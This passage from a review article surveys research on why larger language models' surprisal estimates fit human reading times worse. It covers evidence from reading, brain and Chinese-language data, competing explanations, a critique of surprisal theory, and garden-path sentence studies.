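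For most model sizes, the fit to both sets of reading times was best after 1,000 training steps of 2,097,152 tokens each, or about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training. At that point, fit did not systematically improve or worsen with model size. With further training, perplexity kept falling but the fit got worse, and by the end, the larger the model, the worse its fit.

Oh and Schuler then trained eight smaller models, the largest the same size as the smallest Pythia, for 10,000 steps. For the smallest of these, the fit to reading times peaked later, at about 2,000 steps, and then stayed level. After 10,000 steps, fit improved with size up to a model with two layers and worsened beyond it. When fit was plotted against the logarithm of perplexity, models of different sizes and stages of training lay on one continuous curve, with fit improving as perplexity fell, peaking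 and then declining.

The older studies fall on the rising part of this curve. Goodkind and Bicknell's models were trained on 0.8 billion words, and in that range better models still fit reading times better. This explanation is broadly convincing, although it applies a curve measured on transformers to n-gram models and an LSTM. The peak's location is also approximate. The regressions had no frequency term, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that adding one might move the peak.

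The peak doesn't correspond to any fixed perplexity. Goodkind and Bicknell's best mixture, which combined an LSTM with a 5-gram model in 2018, had a perplexity of 73 on the Dundee texts. *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) reports 209 for the smallest GPT-2 on the same texts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because GPT-2 was given only the current sentence as context, while the mixture was trained on news, which resembles the newspaper editorials in Dundee. Taken at face value, they would put the mixture far beyond GPT-2 on the curve.

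### Had the models already seen the texts?

Most of the texts in reading experiments are available online, so a model's training data may have included them, as Shain and colleagues suspected of GPT-3. If larger models memorize more, that could also make them fit reading times worse.

Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched Pythia's training text and an open reconstruction of GPT-2's for the passages of five English datasets. For each passage, they found the longest run of tokens that also occurred in the training text. Only some of the short Provo passages occurred in full, mostly fewer than ten times each. In the other datasets, runs of more than 100 tokens occurred at most twice.

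They then trained three new models, with 28, 70 and 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no more than eleven consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fit reading times worse on all five datasets, this time measured on data not used to fit the equations. Finally, they trained the same models briefly on the test passages. Perplexity and fit both dropped, most for the larger models.

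Inverse scaling can therefore arise without any leak, though a severe leak would exaggerate it. However, the clean models were small, and the search could detect only exact matches, not paraphrases. It is still unknown how much memorized text contributes to the poor fit of the largest models.

### Newer models and instruction tuning

Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) compared 26 models, including some larger and more recent than Oh and Schuler's. The models included Meta's LLaMA-2 (up to 70 billion parameters), Falcon (up to 40 billion), and several versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Their regressions controlled for word length, word frequency, and the surprisal of the two preceding words. The table gives some of the results for base models, which were trained only to predict text.

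| Model | Natural Stories: perplexity | Gain | Dundee: perplexity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 94 | 15.6 | 209 | 15.2 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 65 | 10.9 | 159 | 10.2 |
| OPT, 125 million | 109 | 15.5 | 232 | 15.7 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 68 | 11.8 | 161 | 10.5 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 49 | 7.8 | 94 | 10.3 |
| Falcon, 7 billion | 50 | 7.6 | 98 | 9.1 |
| Falcon, 40 billion | 41 | 5.4 | 78 | 8.5 |
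| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 45 | 6.4 | 76 | 10.3 |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion | 38 | 4.5 | 78 | 8.2 |

On Natural Stories, the gain from surprisal falls steadily as perplexity falls, and the largest LLaMA-2 model's gain is less than a third of the smallest GPT-2's. On Dundee, most of the decline is among the small models. OPT's perplexity drops by two fifths between 1.3 and 66 billion parameters, but the gain hardly changes. The trend is thus weaker and less regular for the eye-tracking data once the baseline is more complete. Surprisal still significantly improved the prediction of reading times for all 26 models, so the answer to the first of the three questions doesn't depend on choosing a small model.

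Kuribayashi and colleagues also examined instruction tuning, the further training on instructions and preferred answers that turns a base model into an assistant. Tuning had no consistent effect on how well surprisal fit reading times. The tuned model fit better than its base version in eight of fourteen comparisons and worse in six. Tuning usually raises perplexity, and among base models higher perplexity goes with a better fit, but tuned models usually fit worse than base models of similar perplexity. For example, tuning raised the perplexity of the largest LLaMA-2 on Natural Stories from 38 to 52 and its gain from 4.5 to 5.6, whereas OPT models with perplexities close to 52 have gains of about 8. Across surprisal and two related measures of uncertainty, tuned models fell below the base models' trend line in 32 of 34 cases.

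They also put instructions before each sentence, such as to complete it as simply as possible or to predict the next word as a human would. Some of these prompts improved the fit, but the tuned models still fit worse than small base models. Asking the models directly how hard a word would be to process worked less well than using their probabilities.

LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and recent studies have mostly used older models. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, used Gemini 3.6 to write comprehension questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to answer them, but computed surprisals with GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, used GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with at most 6.9 billion parameters. One reason is that few model families come in several sizes trained on identical text, with checkpoints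 saved during training. Companies also often restrict access to their models' full probabilities. Nobody has yet shown where the models of late 2026 fall on the curve. It is reasonable to guess that the trend extends to them, but the flat stretch in the Dundee results suggests that the decline may not be steady.

The poor fit is also limited to a model's final output, from which perplexity is calculated. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can convert the state after any layer into a provisional prediction of the next word. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues did this for 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families. When they used the best layer of each model, larger models fit reading data at least as well as smaller ones. On the self-paced Natural Stories data, the average gain in fit was more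 than three times as large in the first fifth of the layers as in the last fifth.

Riccio and Maturo note that this analysis picked the best layer for each dataset after the fact and measured the fit on the same data. This favors large models, which have more layers to choose from. Selection cannot fully explain the result, because in many of the larger models well over half of the internal layers beat the best final-layer result in their family. But the finding does not help anyone who uses ordinary perplexity, which is computed from the last layer.

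### Brain responses

Reading time is only one sign of effort, and inverse scaling might be specific to it. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, repeated the comparison of the seventeen models using data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. In one dataset, 78 people listened to recordings of the Natural Stories texts. The other dataset combined two experiments, in which eight and six people read short passages. There, Lin and Schuler used the surprisal of each sentence's last word to predict the response to the whole sentence.

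Larger models predicted the brain data worse in both datasets (p < 0.01 and p < 0.05). The decline was less regular than with reading times, perhaps because imaging data are much noisier. When Lin and Schuler averaged over participants, the decline remained significant only for the listeners. They expect newer and larger models to do substantially worse still, but they did not test any.

Larger models fit reading times worse, but they fit electrical recordings of brain activity better. About 400 milliseconds after a word appears, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage, the N400, which tends to be larger when the word is unexpected. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026), a conference poster, compared Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters on N400 data from nine studies and reading times from four datasets.

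| Stage of training | Fit to reading times | Fit to the N400 |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 billion tokens | Improves with training | Poor, no change |
| After 2 billion tokens | Worsens with training and with size | Improves with training and with size |

The table's reading-time results confirm the two-billion-token peak on more datasets. According to Michaelov and Bergen, models improve most at simple next-word prediction up to that point, and afterwards get better at producing coherent text. They suggest that reading times depend more on surface statistics and the N400 more on meaning. If so, larger models may better reflect what readers eventually understand but be worse at capturing what determines their reading speed. The contrast may also come partly from different materials, since experimenters typically record the N400 only at the last word of a sentence but reading times at nearly every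 word.

### Chinese readers and an English exception

Nearly all of this evidence comes from English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports on five models of 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens of Chinese and tested on eye-tracking data for three kinds of text. Two earlier studies had found no reliable effect of surprisal in Mandarin. With more than 570,000 reading times and models trained on Chinese, surprisal improved the predictions for every model size, kind of text and measure. Whether larger models did better depended on the kind of text. The gains below are for total fixation time, averaged over the later part of training. Gains grow with the number of observations, so they can be compared only within a row.

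| Text | Readers | Gain, 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 30 | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 98 | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 39 | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

For the novel, fit improved with size throughout. For the news reports, fit was best at a medium size, and the largest model's fit peaked after about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure. For the encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model had lost 85% of its peak gain by the end of training. All fifteen gains come from models with the same design and training text, so neither factor can explain why the rows differ.

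Large models' predictions may match readers' more closely in fiction, but only one of the three texts is a story, and it differs from the others in many other ways. The English evidence suggests that genre is not a sufficient explanation, because larger models fit reading times worse on an Agatha Christie novel, one of the datasets in the leakage study.

Kajikawa and colleagues found an exception in English, too. On OneStop, a dataset of 180 people reading newspaper articles, the second-smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times consistently better than the smallest. The reversal is small and involves only the two smallest models in one family, but OneStop has far more readers than Dundee, on which much of the earlier evidence depends. The smallest model therefore doesn't always fit best. Still, in most datasets, more training and more parameters stop improving the fit beyond some point and often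 worsen it.

### The text stays the same

In each of these comparisons, people read a text once and researchers then scored it with many models. OPT's perplexity on Natural Stories falls from 109 to 49 between its smallest and largest versions, but the reading times are the same for both. The larger model's worse fit means its surprisals are a poorer guide to which words slowed readers down, mainly because it predicts rare words better than people do. It doesn't show that texts with low perplexity are hard to read, since testing that would require comparing different texts under one model.

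A poor fit on single words also doesn't show how well a model ranks whole passages, because the errors might cancel out in an average or add up. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) tests passage ranking separately, with models that include LLaMA-2 and Mistral.

The three Chinese texts allow a crude comparison of the second kind. Zhu and colleagues calculated their perplexities with a single model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

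| Text | Perplexity | Mean total fixation time per word |
|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 60.9 | 282 ms |
| News reports | 46.6 | 290 ms |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 31.5 | 359 ms |

Readers spent the most time per word on the text with the lowest perplexity. But different people read each text, and those who read the encyclopedia-style passages had to answer questions after each one, which may have made them read more carefully. A fair test would give comparable readers the same content in two versions.

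## Why stronger models fit reading times worse

The reading times are the same for every model, so a worse fit must come from the surprisals. Researchers have traced the problem to particular words by examining residuals, the differences between measured reading times and those a regression predicted. They largely agree on which words are responsible but agree much less on why.

### Names and other rare words

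Oh and Schuler labeled every word in Natural Stories and Dundee with its part of speech, its place in the sentence structure, and whether it belonged to a name. For each group of words, they measured how fast the error grew as perplexity fell across the models in a family. They then set aside the group whose error grew fastest and repeated the search on the remaining words.

Names were among the top groups for every model family on both datasets, along with other nouns and adjectives. Readers spent longer on these words than the regressions predicted, and the error grew with model size. In most of these groups, the largest model's average surprisal was more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, a wider gap than for the text as a whole.

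Earlier experiments found that people take longer to process a name such as "Elvis Presley" than a common noun phrase such as "a singer", because the name calls up more associations. But a language model can predict "Presley" almost perfectly from "Elvis", so its surprisal underestimates the reading time. Larger models are especially good at completing names, which makes the mismatch worse.

For some function words, such as "could" and "because", the larger models' regressions instead predicted reading times that were too long, even though large and small models gave these words similar surprisals. The regression itself causes this error. As an invented example, suppose readers need exactly 3 extra milliseconds for each bit of a small model's surprisal, and a large model gives two of three words lower surprisal than the small model does.

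| Word | Readers' extra time | Surprisal, small model | Surprisal, large model | Extra time predicted from large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| could | 12 ms | 4 bits | 4 bits | 18.5 ms |
| teacher | 24 ms | 8 bits | 6 bits | 27.8 ms |
| a rare surname | 36 ms | 12 bits | 6 bits | 27.8 ms |

The large model's surprisals are lower overall, so it takes a steeper slope to fit the same reading times. If the line passes through zero, the best slope is 4.6 milliseconds per bit. The predicted reading time is then still too low for the surname and now too high for "could".

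Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, argue that rarity explains the pattern better than part of speech. They compared 25 models from four families on four English datasets and divided the words into five groups by frequency. In every dataset, the fit declined most steeply for the rarest fifth as models grew. The regressions already included word frequency, which could have corrected for surprisals that were uniformly too low for rare words. Presumably the decline remained because large models predict some rare words far better than others.

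Copies of Pythia saved during training fit reading times best at step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. In the first 256 steps, surprisal fell mainly for common words. It then fell for rarer words, and models of different sizes gave these words similar surprisals until step 1,000. From step 2,000 onwards, the larger models predicted rare words better than the smaller ones. The errors in predicted reading times for these words first shrank and then grew again, fastest for the largest models. This explains why both extra training and extra parameters worsen the fit.

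Oh and colleagues then gave the fully trained Pythia models only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. The surprisal of rare words rose for every model, and most for the largest, so the large models had been using distant text more. But even with nine tokens, the large models predicted rare words better than the small ones did. Their advantage therefore comes both from using more distant text and from stronger associations between nearby words. The analysis covers only English and leaves out delayed effects of earlier words.

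The associations that models learn are partly facts, which readers may not know. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion. In one of their examples, Llama 3 gives high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including the correct next word, "Carrington". Another example is "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which is followed by "Tupelo". If a model has memorized this fact and gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.9, while a reader who has never learned it gives the word a probability of 0.001, the surprisal is 0.15 bits for the model and 10 bits for the reader. At 3 milliseconds per bit, the model's surprisal predicts a reading time about 30 milliseconds too short.

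Memorized facts can also change which of two texts looks easier. Suppose a small model gives two 100-word texts the same mean surprisal of 5 bits per word, or a perplexity of 32, and one of them contains ten rare names. A large model gives each name 6 bits less surprisal and leaves every other word the same. The perplexity of the text with the names drops to 21 while the other stays at 32, but a reader who doesn't know the names reads neither text any faster.

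### Do readers rely on the last word or two?

Michaelov and Levy propose instead that simple statistics of short word sequences largely determine how fast people read ordinary text, so a model fits best when its predictions resemble those of an n-gram model. Large models would then fit worse because their predictions come to depend on more complex patterns.

They first tested n-gram models directly, counting sequences of one to five words in six text collections that ranged from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. When a longer sequence was missing, they used a shorter one. They then compared the resulting surprisals with the average eye-tracking times for 2,449 words from the 55 Provo passages. They report 470 readers, but *Probing for Reading Times* and Oh and colleagues both give 84 for the same dataset.

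Word frequency and two-word statistics correlated best with reading time. They did about equally well, except for the first fixation, where two-word statistics did clearly better. From three words upwards, the correlation fell with each added word. Larger text collections also tended to give lower correlations for these longer sequences, but helped slightly for one and two words. Counts from C4, a cleaned sample of the whole web, correlated better with reading times than expected for a collection of its size, perhaps because the other collections contain more carefully selected text.

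This ranking contradicts Goodkind and Bicknell's 2018 comparison, in which a 5-gram model fit reading times much better than a 2-gram model. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the earlier study used too little text, about a billion tokens, for inverse scaling to appear. Their own method may matter as much, because they report simple correlations without the usual control for word length. Common words tend to be short, so some of the apparent effect of frequency may be an effect of length.

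Their second test used neural models: the Pythia models, open replications of two GPT-2 models, and the Gemstone family of 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters. For each model at many points in its training, they calculated how closely its surprisals correlated with reading times and with n-gram surprisals, then checked whether the two correlations rose and fell together. They also added GECO, the dataset of people reading an Agatha Christie novel. The table shows how strongly the two correlations were related for first-pass time, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect proportion.

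| Models | Dataset | Word frequency | Two-word statistics | Three-word statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Provo | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 |
| Pythia | GECO | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Open GPT-2 | Provo | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 |
| Open GPT-2 | GECO | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Gemstone | Provo | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 |
| Gemstone | GECO | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

The Pythia models' surprisals were closest to two-word and three-word statistics after about 1,000 training steps, which is also when they fit reading times best. The correlation between the two measures is very strong across three model families. But both measures rise and then fall during training, so anything else that rises and falls at the same time would also correlate with them. At step 1,000 the models also have not yet learned to predict most rare words, so the table cannot show which of these two facts explains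 the better fit to reading times.

Michaelov and Levy expect n-grams to matter because the eyes move on before the brain has finished processing the previous word. The N400, the brain response that they take to reflect the activation of a word's meaning, appears 300 to 500 milliseconds after the eyes reach the word. Fitting the word into the sentence takes longer still. If the eyes spend 250 milliseconds on each of two words and 40 moving between them, they leave the second word 540 milliseconds after landing on the first. The brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, so it must start preparing to leave the second word within about 430 milliseconds of the eyes reaching the first. Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450. On either figure, the brain is still retrieving the first word's meaning when it starts preparing to leave the second. A prediction based on fully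 understanding the text so far would often come too late, but one based on word pairs requires only that the reader has recognized the previous word.

They limit the claim to ordinary text, which writers try to make coherent, and exclude sentences that experimenters design to be difficult. They accept that distant words affect reading and that people form more complex predictions, which the N400 appears to reflect. Their argument applies mainly to first-pass time, although they expect other measures to behave similarly because readers fixate most words only once. It does not explain why the best neural models correlate slightly better with reading times than n-gram counts do. Neural models may estimate the same statistics better, or they may capture something else that affects eye movements, such as how closely words are related in meaning.

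Inverse scaling is at least as clear in self-paced reading, where readers press a key to move on, as in eye tracking. The timing argument relies on a calculation about eye movements, so it cannot explain the self-paced reading result without an additional assumption about key presses.

### Inner layers, memory and confidence

Other researchers have tried to restore large models' fit to reading times, either by taking predictions from their internal layers or by changing how they use context and probability.

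Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the inner layers of large models fit reading times well, but which layers fit best depends on the reading task. Early layers did best for self-paced reading of Natural Stories, in which participants press a key to see each word. The Maze task on the same texts requires more attention to context, because participants must choose the real next word over a false one. Late layers did best on this task, with an average gain of 31.8 in the last fifth of the layers and 1.6 in the first.

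Their further analyses link the inner layers to both explanations above. Predictions from early layers resemble two-word statistics, and the resemblance weakens steadily with depth. On Dundee, switching from the last layer to the best one reduced errors most for long and infrequent words. Early layers therefore seem to make limited use of context and to give rare words a more human-like surprisal. The pattern is less clear outside English. In tests with multilingual models on 13 languages, the last layer was seldom the best, but the best layers lay deeper than in English, and larger models still fit worse in several languages.

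*Probing for Reading Times* predicted reading times directly from a layer's internal state, which in mGPT is 2,048 numbers per word, rather than from surprisal. In English, early layers predicted first fixations and first-pass times better than surprisal did, but surprisal predicted total fixation time better. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal or a similar single-number predictor was often at least as good, depending on the measure of reading time. A regression with thousands of inputs can pick up word length, frequency and much else, so its success is weak evidence that readers' predictions resemble those of an early layer.

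The memory account attributes the worse fit to a transformer's exact access to everything in its context window. Oh and Linzen give the example of a text that mentions onions and then mentions them again thousands of words later. A transformer can use the first mention to predict the second, but a reader may well have forgotten it. People also confuse similar words in memory. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", they struggle to work out what ate the malt and slow down at "ate", but model surprisals don't predict the slowdown. Several studies found that surprisals fit reading times better when the researchers gave the model only the most recent words or made it weight them more heavily.

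Limiting a model's memory doesn't always improve its fit to reading times. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, trained small transformers on 10 million words and later on 100 million, roughly what a child hears by age 5 and by age 12. Half of the models retained the last three to seven words perfectly, but their attention to earlier words faded with distance. Each was paired with a model without fading memory that started from the same random settings and was trained on the same text in the same order. The models with fading memory predicted text better and scored higher on a test of grammar, but their surprisals fit reading times worse on both Natural Stories and Dundee.

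This result is surprising because, with so little training text, a better model should fit reading times better, and a more human-like memory should also help. Thamma and Heilbron checked whether the models had become too good at predicting rare words, as very large models do, and found that this did not explain the result. Their findings don't refute the memory account, because other kinds of fading might work. In the earlier work they review, one way of favoring recent words improved the fit when researchers used it during training, and another did not. But we can't assume that every plausible limit on memory will improve a model's fit to reading times.

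A third way of changing the surprisals is to make the model's predictions less confident. *Temperature-scaling surprisal estimates improve fit to human reading times* (2023) does this with a single number, the temperature T, by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 changes these to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07. The surprisal of the first token rises from 0.15 bits to 0.51. In the same way, scaling raises the surprisal of something the model had predicted confidently, such as "Tupelo".

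The paper's title also asks whether the fit improves for the "right reasons", and one of its analyses rescales only words that the model splits into several tokens. This check is sensible because rare names often consist of several tokens, and the increases in surprisal add up. A name made of three tokens that each had a probability of 0.9 would gain 1.1 bits, while a one-token word with a probability of 0.9 would gain 0.4. The correction might therefore work because of how the model splits words rather than because readers are less confident than models.

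### Evidence that would separate the accounts

These explanations overlap. A model that relies on two-word statistics also uses little context, stores few facts and assigns lower probabilities to rare words. The explanations are hard to separate in ordinary text, but they make different predictions about particular words.

Both "Presley" and "Tupelo" are highly predictable to a large model. Two-word statistics also make "Presley" predictable after "Elvis", but they are almost useless for predicting "Tupelo" after "of". If readers follow two-word statistics, they should read "Presley" quickly and "Tupelo" slowly. If large models fit reading times worse because they have memorized more than readers have, reading times should depend on what each reader knows. A fan of Elvis should then read "Tupelo" faster than other people do, even though the preceding word is the same. An experimenter could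 test this by teaching half the participants an unfamiliar fact the day before and then timing everyone on a sentence that depends on it. An effect on first-pass time would be hard to reconcile with Michaelov and Levy's account, while no effect would count against the memorization account.

Names are a problem for the two-word account. Oh and Schuler found that large models predict the second half of a name too well, and a two-word model trained on enough text should do the same. A model based on word frequency alone would not, since "Presley" is rare wherever it appears. Comparing the two models' residuals on names, with word length held constant, would show whether reading times depend on pairs of words or just the frequency of each word.

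If large models fit badly because readers move on before they can use the whole context, the problem should disappear in slower tasks that make people use it. In the Maze data for Natural Stories, the deepest layers did fit best, as this explanation predicts. But larger models still fit worse, even when Kuribayashi and colleagues chose the best layer of each. The models' superior knowledge explains this more easily than readers' haste, because more time doesn't help a reader guess a fact they have never learned. However, this dataset was the one clear exception to their finding about inner layers, and a second Maze dataset did not show the same pattern.

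Researchers mostly compare models in which knowledge, memory and confidence all increase together. Training models in which these vary separately would help most in distinguishing their effects. One model could have a long memory but few facts, and another could have many facts but access to only the two or three preceding words. The nine-token test by Oh and colleagues comes closest to this separation, and it suggests that restricting context alone will not make a large model's predictions humanlike.

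*Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites more recent work by Kuribayashi's group in which early layers did better on natural reading and deeper layers did better on difficult sentence structures. A single layer, temperature or memory setting may therefore not suit every text.

### Which language model does the theory require?

Cotterell takes inverse scaling as evidence of a problem in surprisal theory itself, which doesn't specify which language model the surprisals should come from. Unless something else restricts the choice of model, one can build a model that reproduces any pattern of reading difficulty.

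We can convert word difficulties into probabilities by raising 2 to the power of minus each word's difficulty and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose only three words can follow "She drank a cup of", and readers, implausibly, slow down most for the most sensible one. One unit of difficulty is 10 milliseconds of reading time.

| Next word | Extra reading time | Difficulty | 2 to the minus difficulty | Probability | Surprisal |
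|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gravel | 10 ms | 1 | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.81 bits |
| soup | 20 ms | 2 | 0.25 | 0.286 | 1.81 bits |
| tea | 30 ms | 3 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 2.81 bits |

Each extra bit of surprisal adds exactly 10 milliseconds, on top of a constant 1.9 milliseconds. Surprisal theory therefore fits the reading times perfectly, even though the model assigns a high probability to people drinking gravel. If readers had slowed down most for "gravel", the same method would have produced a model that assigns a high probability to "tea". To cover whole sentences, the method also needs a condition ensuring that sentences eventually end. An upper limit on how difficult it is to finish a sentence is enough, and such a limit seems to exist for real readers.

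Cotterell's version of the theory allows the constant to differ from one context to the next. Most regressions are stricter, but they have the same problem, at least for reading times from a single text. Only one word follows each context in the text, so a model builder can give that word whatever probability matches its reading time and spread the remainder over words that never appear there.

In practice, according to Cotterell, researchers have relied on what the paper calls the corpus assumption, that the right model is the probability distribution that produced the training texts. Nobody knows this distribution, but training brings a language model closer to it without requiring reading times. The assumption makes the theory testable because it implies that this distribution should predict reading times better than any other.

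Inverse scaling counts against the corpus assumption. If the fit to reading times improves and then worsens as models get closer to the distribution of the texts, some less accurate approximation predicts reading times better than a more accurate one. A small dip in fit would be compatible with the assumption, but Oh and Schuler's results show a long decline across models and datasets. Cotterell also argues that inner layers that fit reading times well don't support the assumption, since it concerns how close a model's predictions are to the texts, and inner layers predict the texts less well.

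Cotterell acknowledges two objections to this conclusion. First, transformers may be unable to represent the true distribution, however large they are. Their fit to reading times could then decline as they approach the nearest distribution they can represent, even if the true one would fit best. This objection becomes harder to defend as models improve. Second, researchers may have chosen the wrong texts. Readers' expectations might come more from conversation than from web pages, and the fit of a model trained on conversation might keep improving. Michaelov and Levy's results for C4 show that the choice of text matters, at least for n-gram models. But researchers would then need a reason to prefer one corpus, just as they now need a reason to prefer one model.

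One might also object that every theory needs additional assumptions before anyone can test it. Newton's second law, for example, doesn't predict a planet's motion until someone specifies the forces. Cotterell accepts the comparison but points out that physicists specified gravity in advance and then used it to predict Neptune's existence. Choosing a language model because it fits the reading times is more like inventing a force to suit each orbit. Other researchers have since gone further than choosing a model and trained one on reading times for ambiguous sentences.

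Cotterell proposes deriving the model from independent facts about readers, such as memory limits that psychologists have measured in other tasks. Several of the remedies above don't meet this standard because they use reading times to choose the model. Researchers do this when they pick the layer or temperature that fits best. In one study that Thamma and Heilbron describe, researchers also fitted the strength of a preference for recent words to reading times. Cotterell's best example is a model by Hahn and colleagues that can keep only a fixed number of words and keeps those most useful for prediction. It correctly predicted reading times for deeply embedded sentences in three experiments, but its probabilities came from GPT-2, which nobody had derived from facts about readers.

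Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object to treating language models as interchangeable, based on a comparison of GPT-2, a Pythia model and RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 and Pythia assigned very similar final probabilities to people's completions of unfinished sentences, with a correlation of 0.92, but reached them in different ways. When Buxó-Lugo and colleagues converted each layer's state into predictions, Pythia's early layers produced mostly fragments of computer code and punctuation, whereas GPT-2's produced common words from the start. The probabilities of these completions rose gradually across Pythia's layers but changed sharply at GPT-2's last layer.

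They conclude that a good fit to reading times doesn't show what kind of process readers use, and that researchers should say in advance which features of a model they consider realistic. They also criticize Oh and Linzen's proposal to give models human-like memory, arguing that adjusting models until they match people improves the fit without improving the theory.

Natural Stories had an alignment error, which its maintainers reported in May 2025. The original release had paired self-paced reading times with the wrong words, off by one position. More than 120 papers cite the dataset. For years, surprisal had seemed to explain the time spent on a word when the times belonged to its neighbor, perhaps partly because a word can affect reading times on later words. The error weakens any conclusion that depends on the original self-paced data alone. Inverse scaling also appears in Dundee, GECO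 and Provo, so the evidence for it does not come only from Natural Stories.

Cotterell replies that the objection to interchangeable models would apply to any way of measuring surprisal, because surprisal theory describes what readers compute but not how, and any measurement has to use some particular mechanism. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues try to avoid this problem by restricting their objection to "black box" models. But Cotterell finds no definition of the term in their paper, nor any test that would classify a transformer, but not a probabilistic grammar, as a black box.

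The reply works for final probabilities, which are all that matter under Levy's bottleneck argument. It works less well for research on inner layers, which depends on how a model reaches those probabilities. Surprisal from an early layer of GPT-2 may measure something quite different from surprisal from an early layer of Pythia, so a good fit for either would need its own explanation.

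## Garden-path sentences: hard reading that surprisal underestimates

Readers rarely have to analyze a sentence twice in ordinary text, so the reading times behind inverse scaling hardly test how such sentences affect reading. Psycholinguists write garden-path sentences to force this reanalysis. The opening words lead the reader to one grammatical analysis, and a later word rules it out, as in Hale's "The horse raced past the barn fell." Researchers can now use language models to check whether a word like "fell" is improbable enough to explain how much readers slow down.

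### One sentence, word by word

Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) used the sentence "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*. The sentence means that a girl who was served lamb stayed calm, but few readers see this at first.

| Next words | What the reader probably makes of them |
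|---|---|
| The girl | The sentence is about a girl. |
| fed | She gave food to someone or something. |
| the lamb | She gave food to a lamb. |
| remained | The sentence already has a main verb, so "remained" doesn't fit. "Fed" must mean "who was fed", and the lamb is her dinner. |
| relatively calm | The girl who got the lamb stayed calm. |

In the control sentence, "The girl who was fed the lamb remained relatively calm", the words "who was" prevent the mistake. The garden-path effect is the difference in reading time between the two versions from "remained" onwards. The words there are the same in both, so their length and frequency cannot explain the difference. Researchers usually measure the effect on the word that resolves the ambiguity and the two words after it, because readers in self-paced experiments often slow down a word late.

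Most of the experiments use three kinds of garden-path sentence, each missing words or a comma that would help the reader parse it. The example lacks "who was". "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" lacks a comma after "attacked", and "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" lacks "that" after "found".

### From bits to milliseconds

If surprisal explains the whole garden-path effect, each bit of surprisal must add the same reading time in these sentences as in any other. Experimenters therefore mix garden-path sentences with ordinary ones, called fillers, and use the fillers to estimate the milliseconds added per bit. They multiply this estimate by the difference in surprisal between the ambiguous sentence and its control, and compare the result with the measured slowdown.

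Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, ran this test with two LSTMs. One was trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia and the other on soap-opera dialogue, in case Wikipedia's long sentences made complicated grammar look too probable. The reading times came from two online self-paced experiments, one in which 224 people read sentences without the comma or without "that", and another in which 73 people read sentences without "who was".

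In the filler sentences, reading slowed by about 2 milliseconds per bit of surprisal, spread over the three words after the surprising one. The measured effects, averaged over the three critical words, were 28 milliseconds for the missing comma, 22 for the missing "who was" and 15 for the missing "that". Both models predicted a slowdown for every kind of sentence, but a much smaller one than was measured. They also predicted a slightly larger effect for the missing "that" than for the missing comma, the reverse of the measured order. Assuming a larger slowdown per bit would raise all the predictions together, so it could not correct the order.

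Van Schijndel and Linzen also checked whether the models could produce high enough surprisals. They estimated that explaining the 28 milliseconds would take 14 extra bits, bringing the critical word's total to about 18 bits, a probability of about four in a million. Both models regularly gave other words surprisals that high. The Wikipedia model's predictions also reflected the misleading analysis. In the ambiguous sentences it gave high probability to continuations that fit the wrong reading, such as a full stop, and in the controls it gave high probability to a verb.

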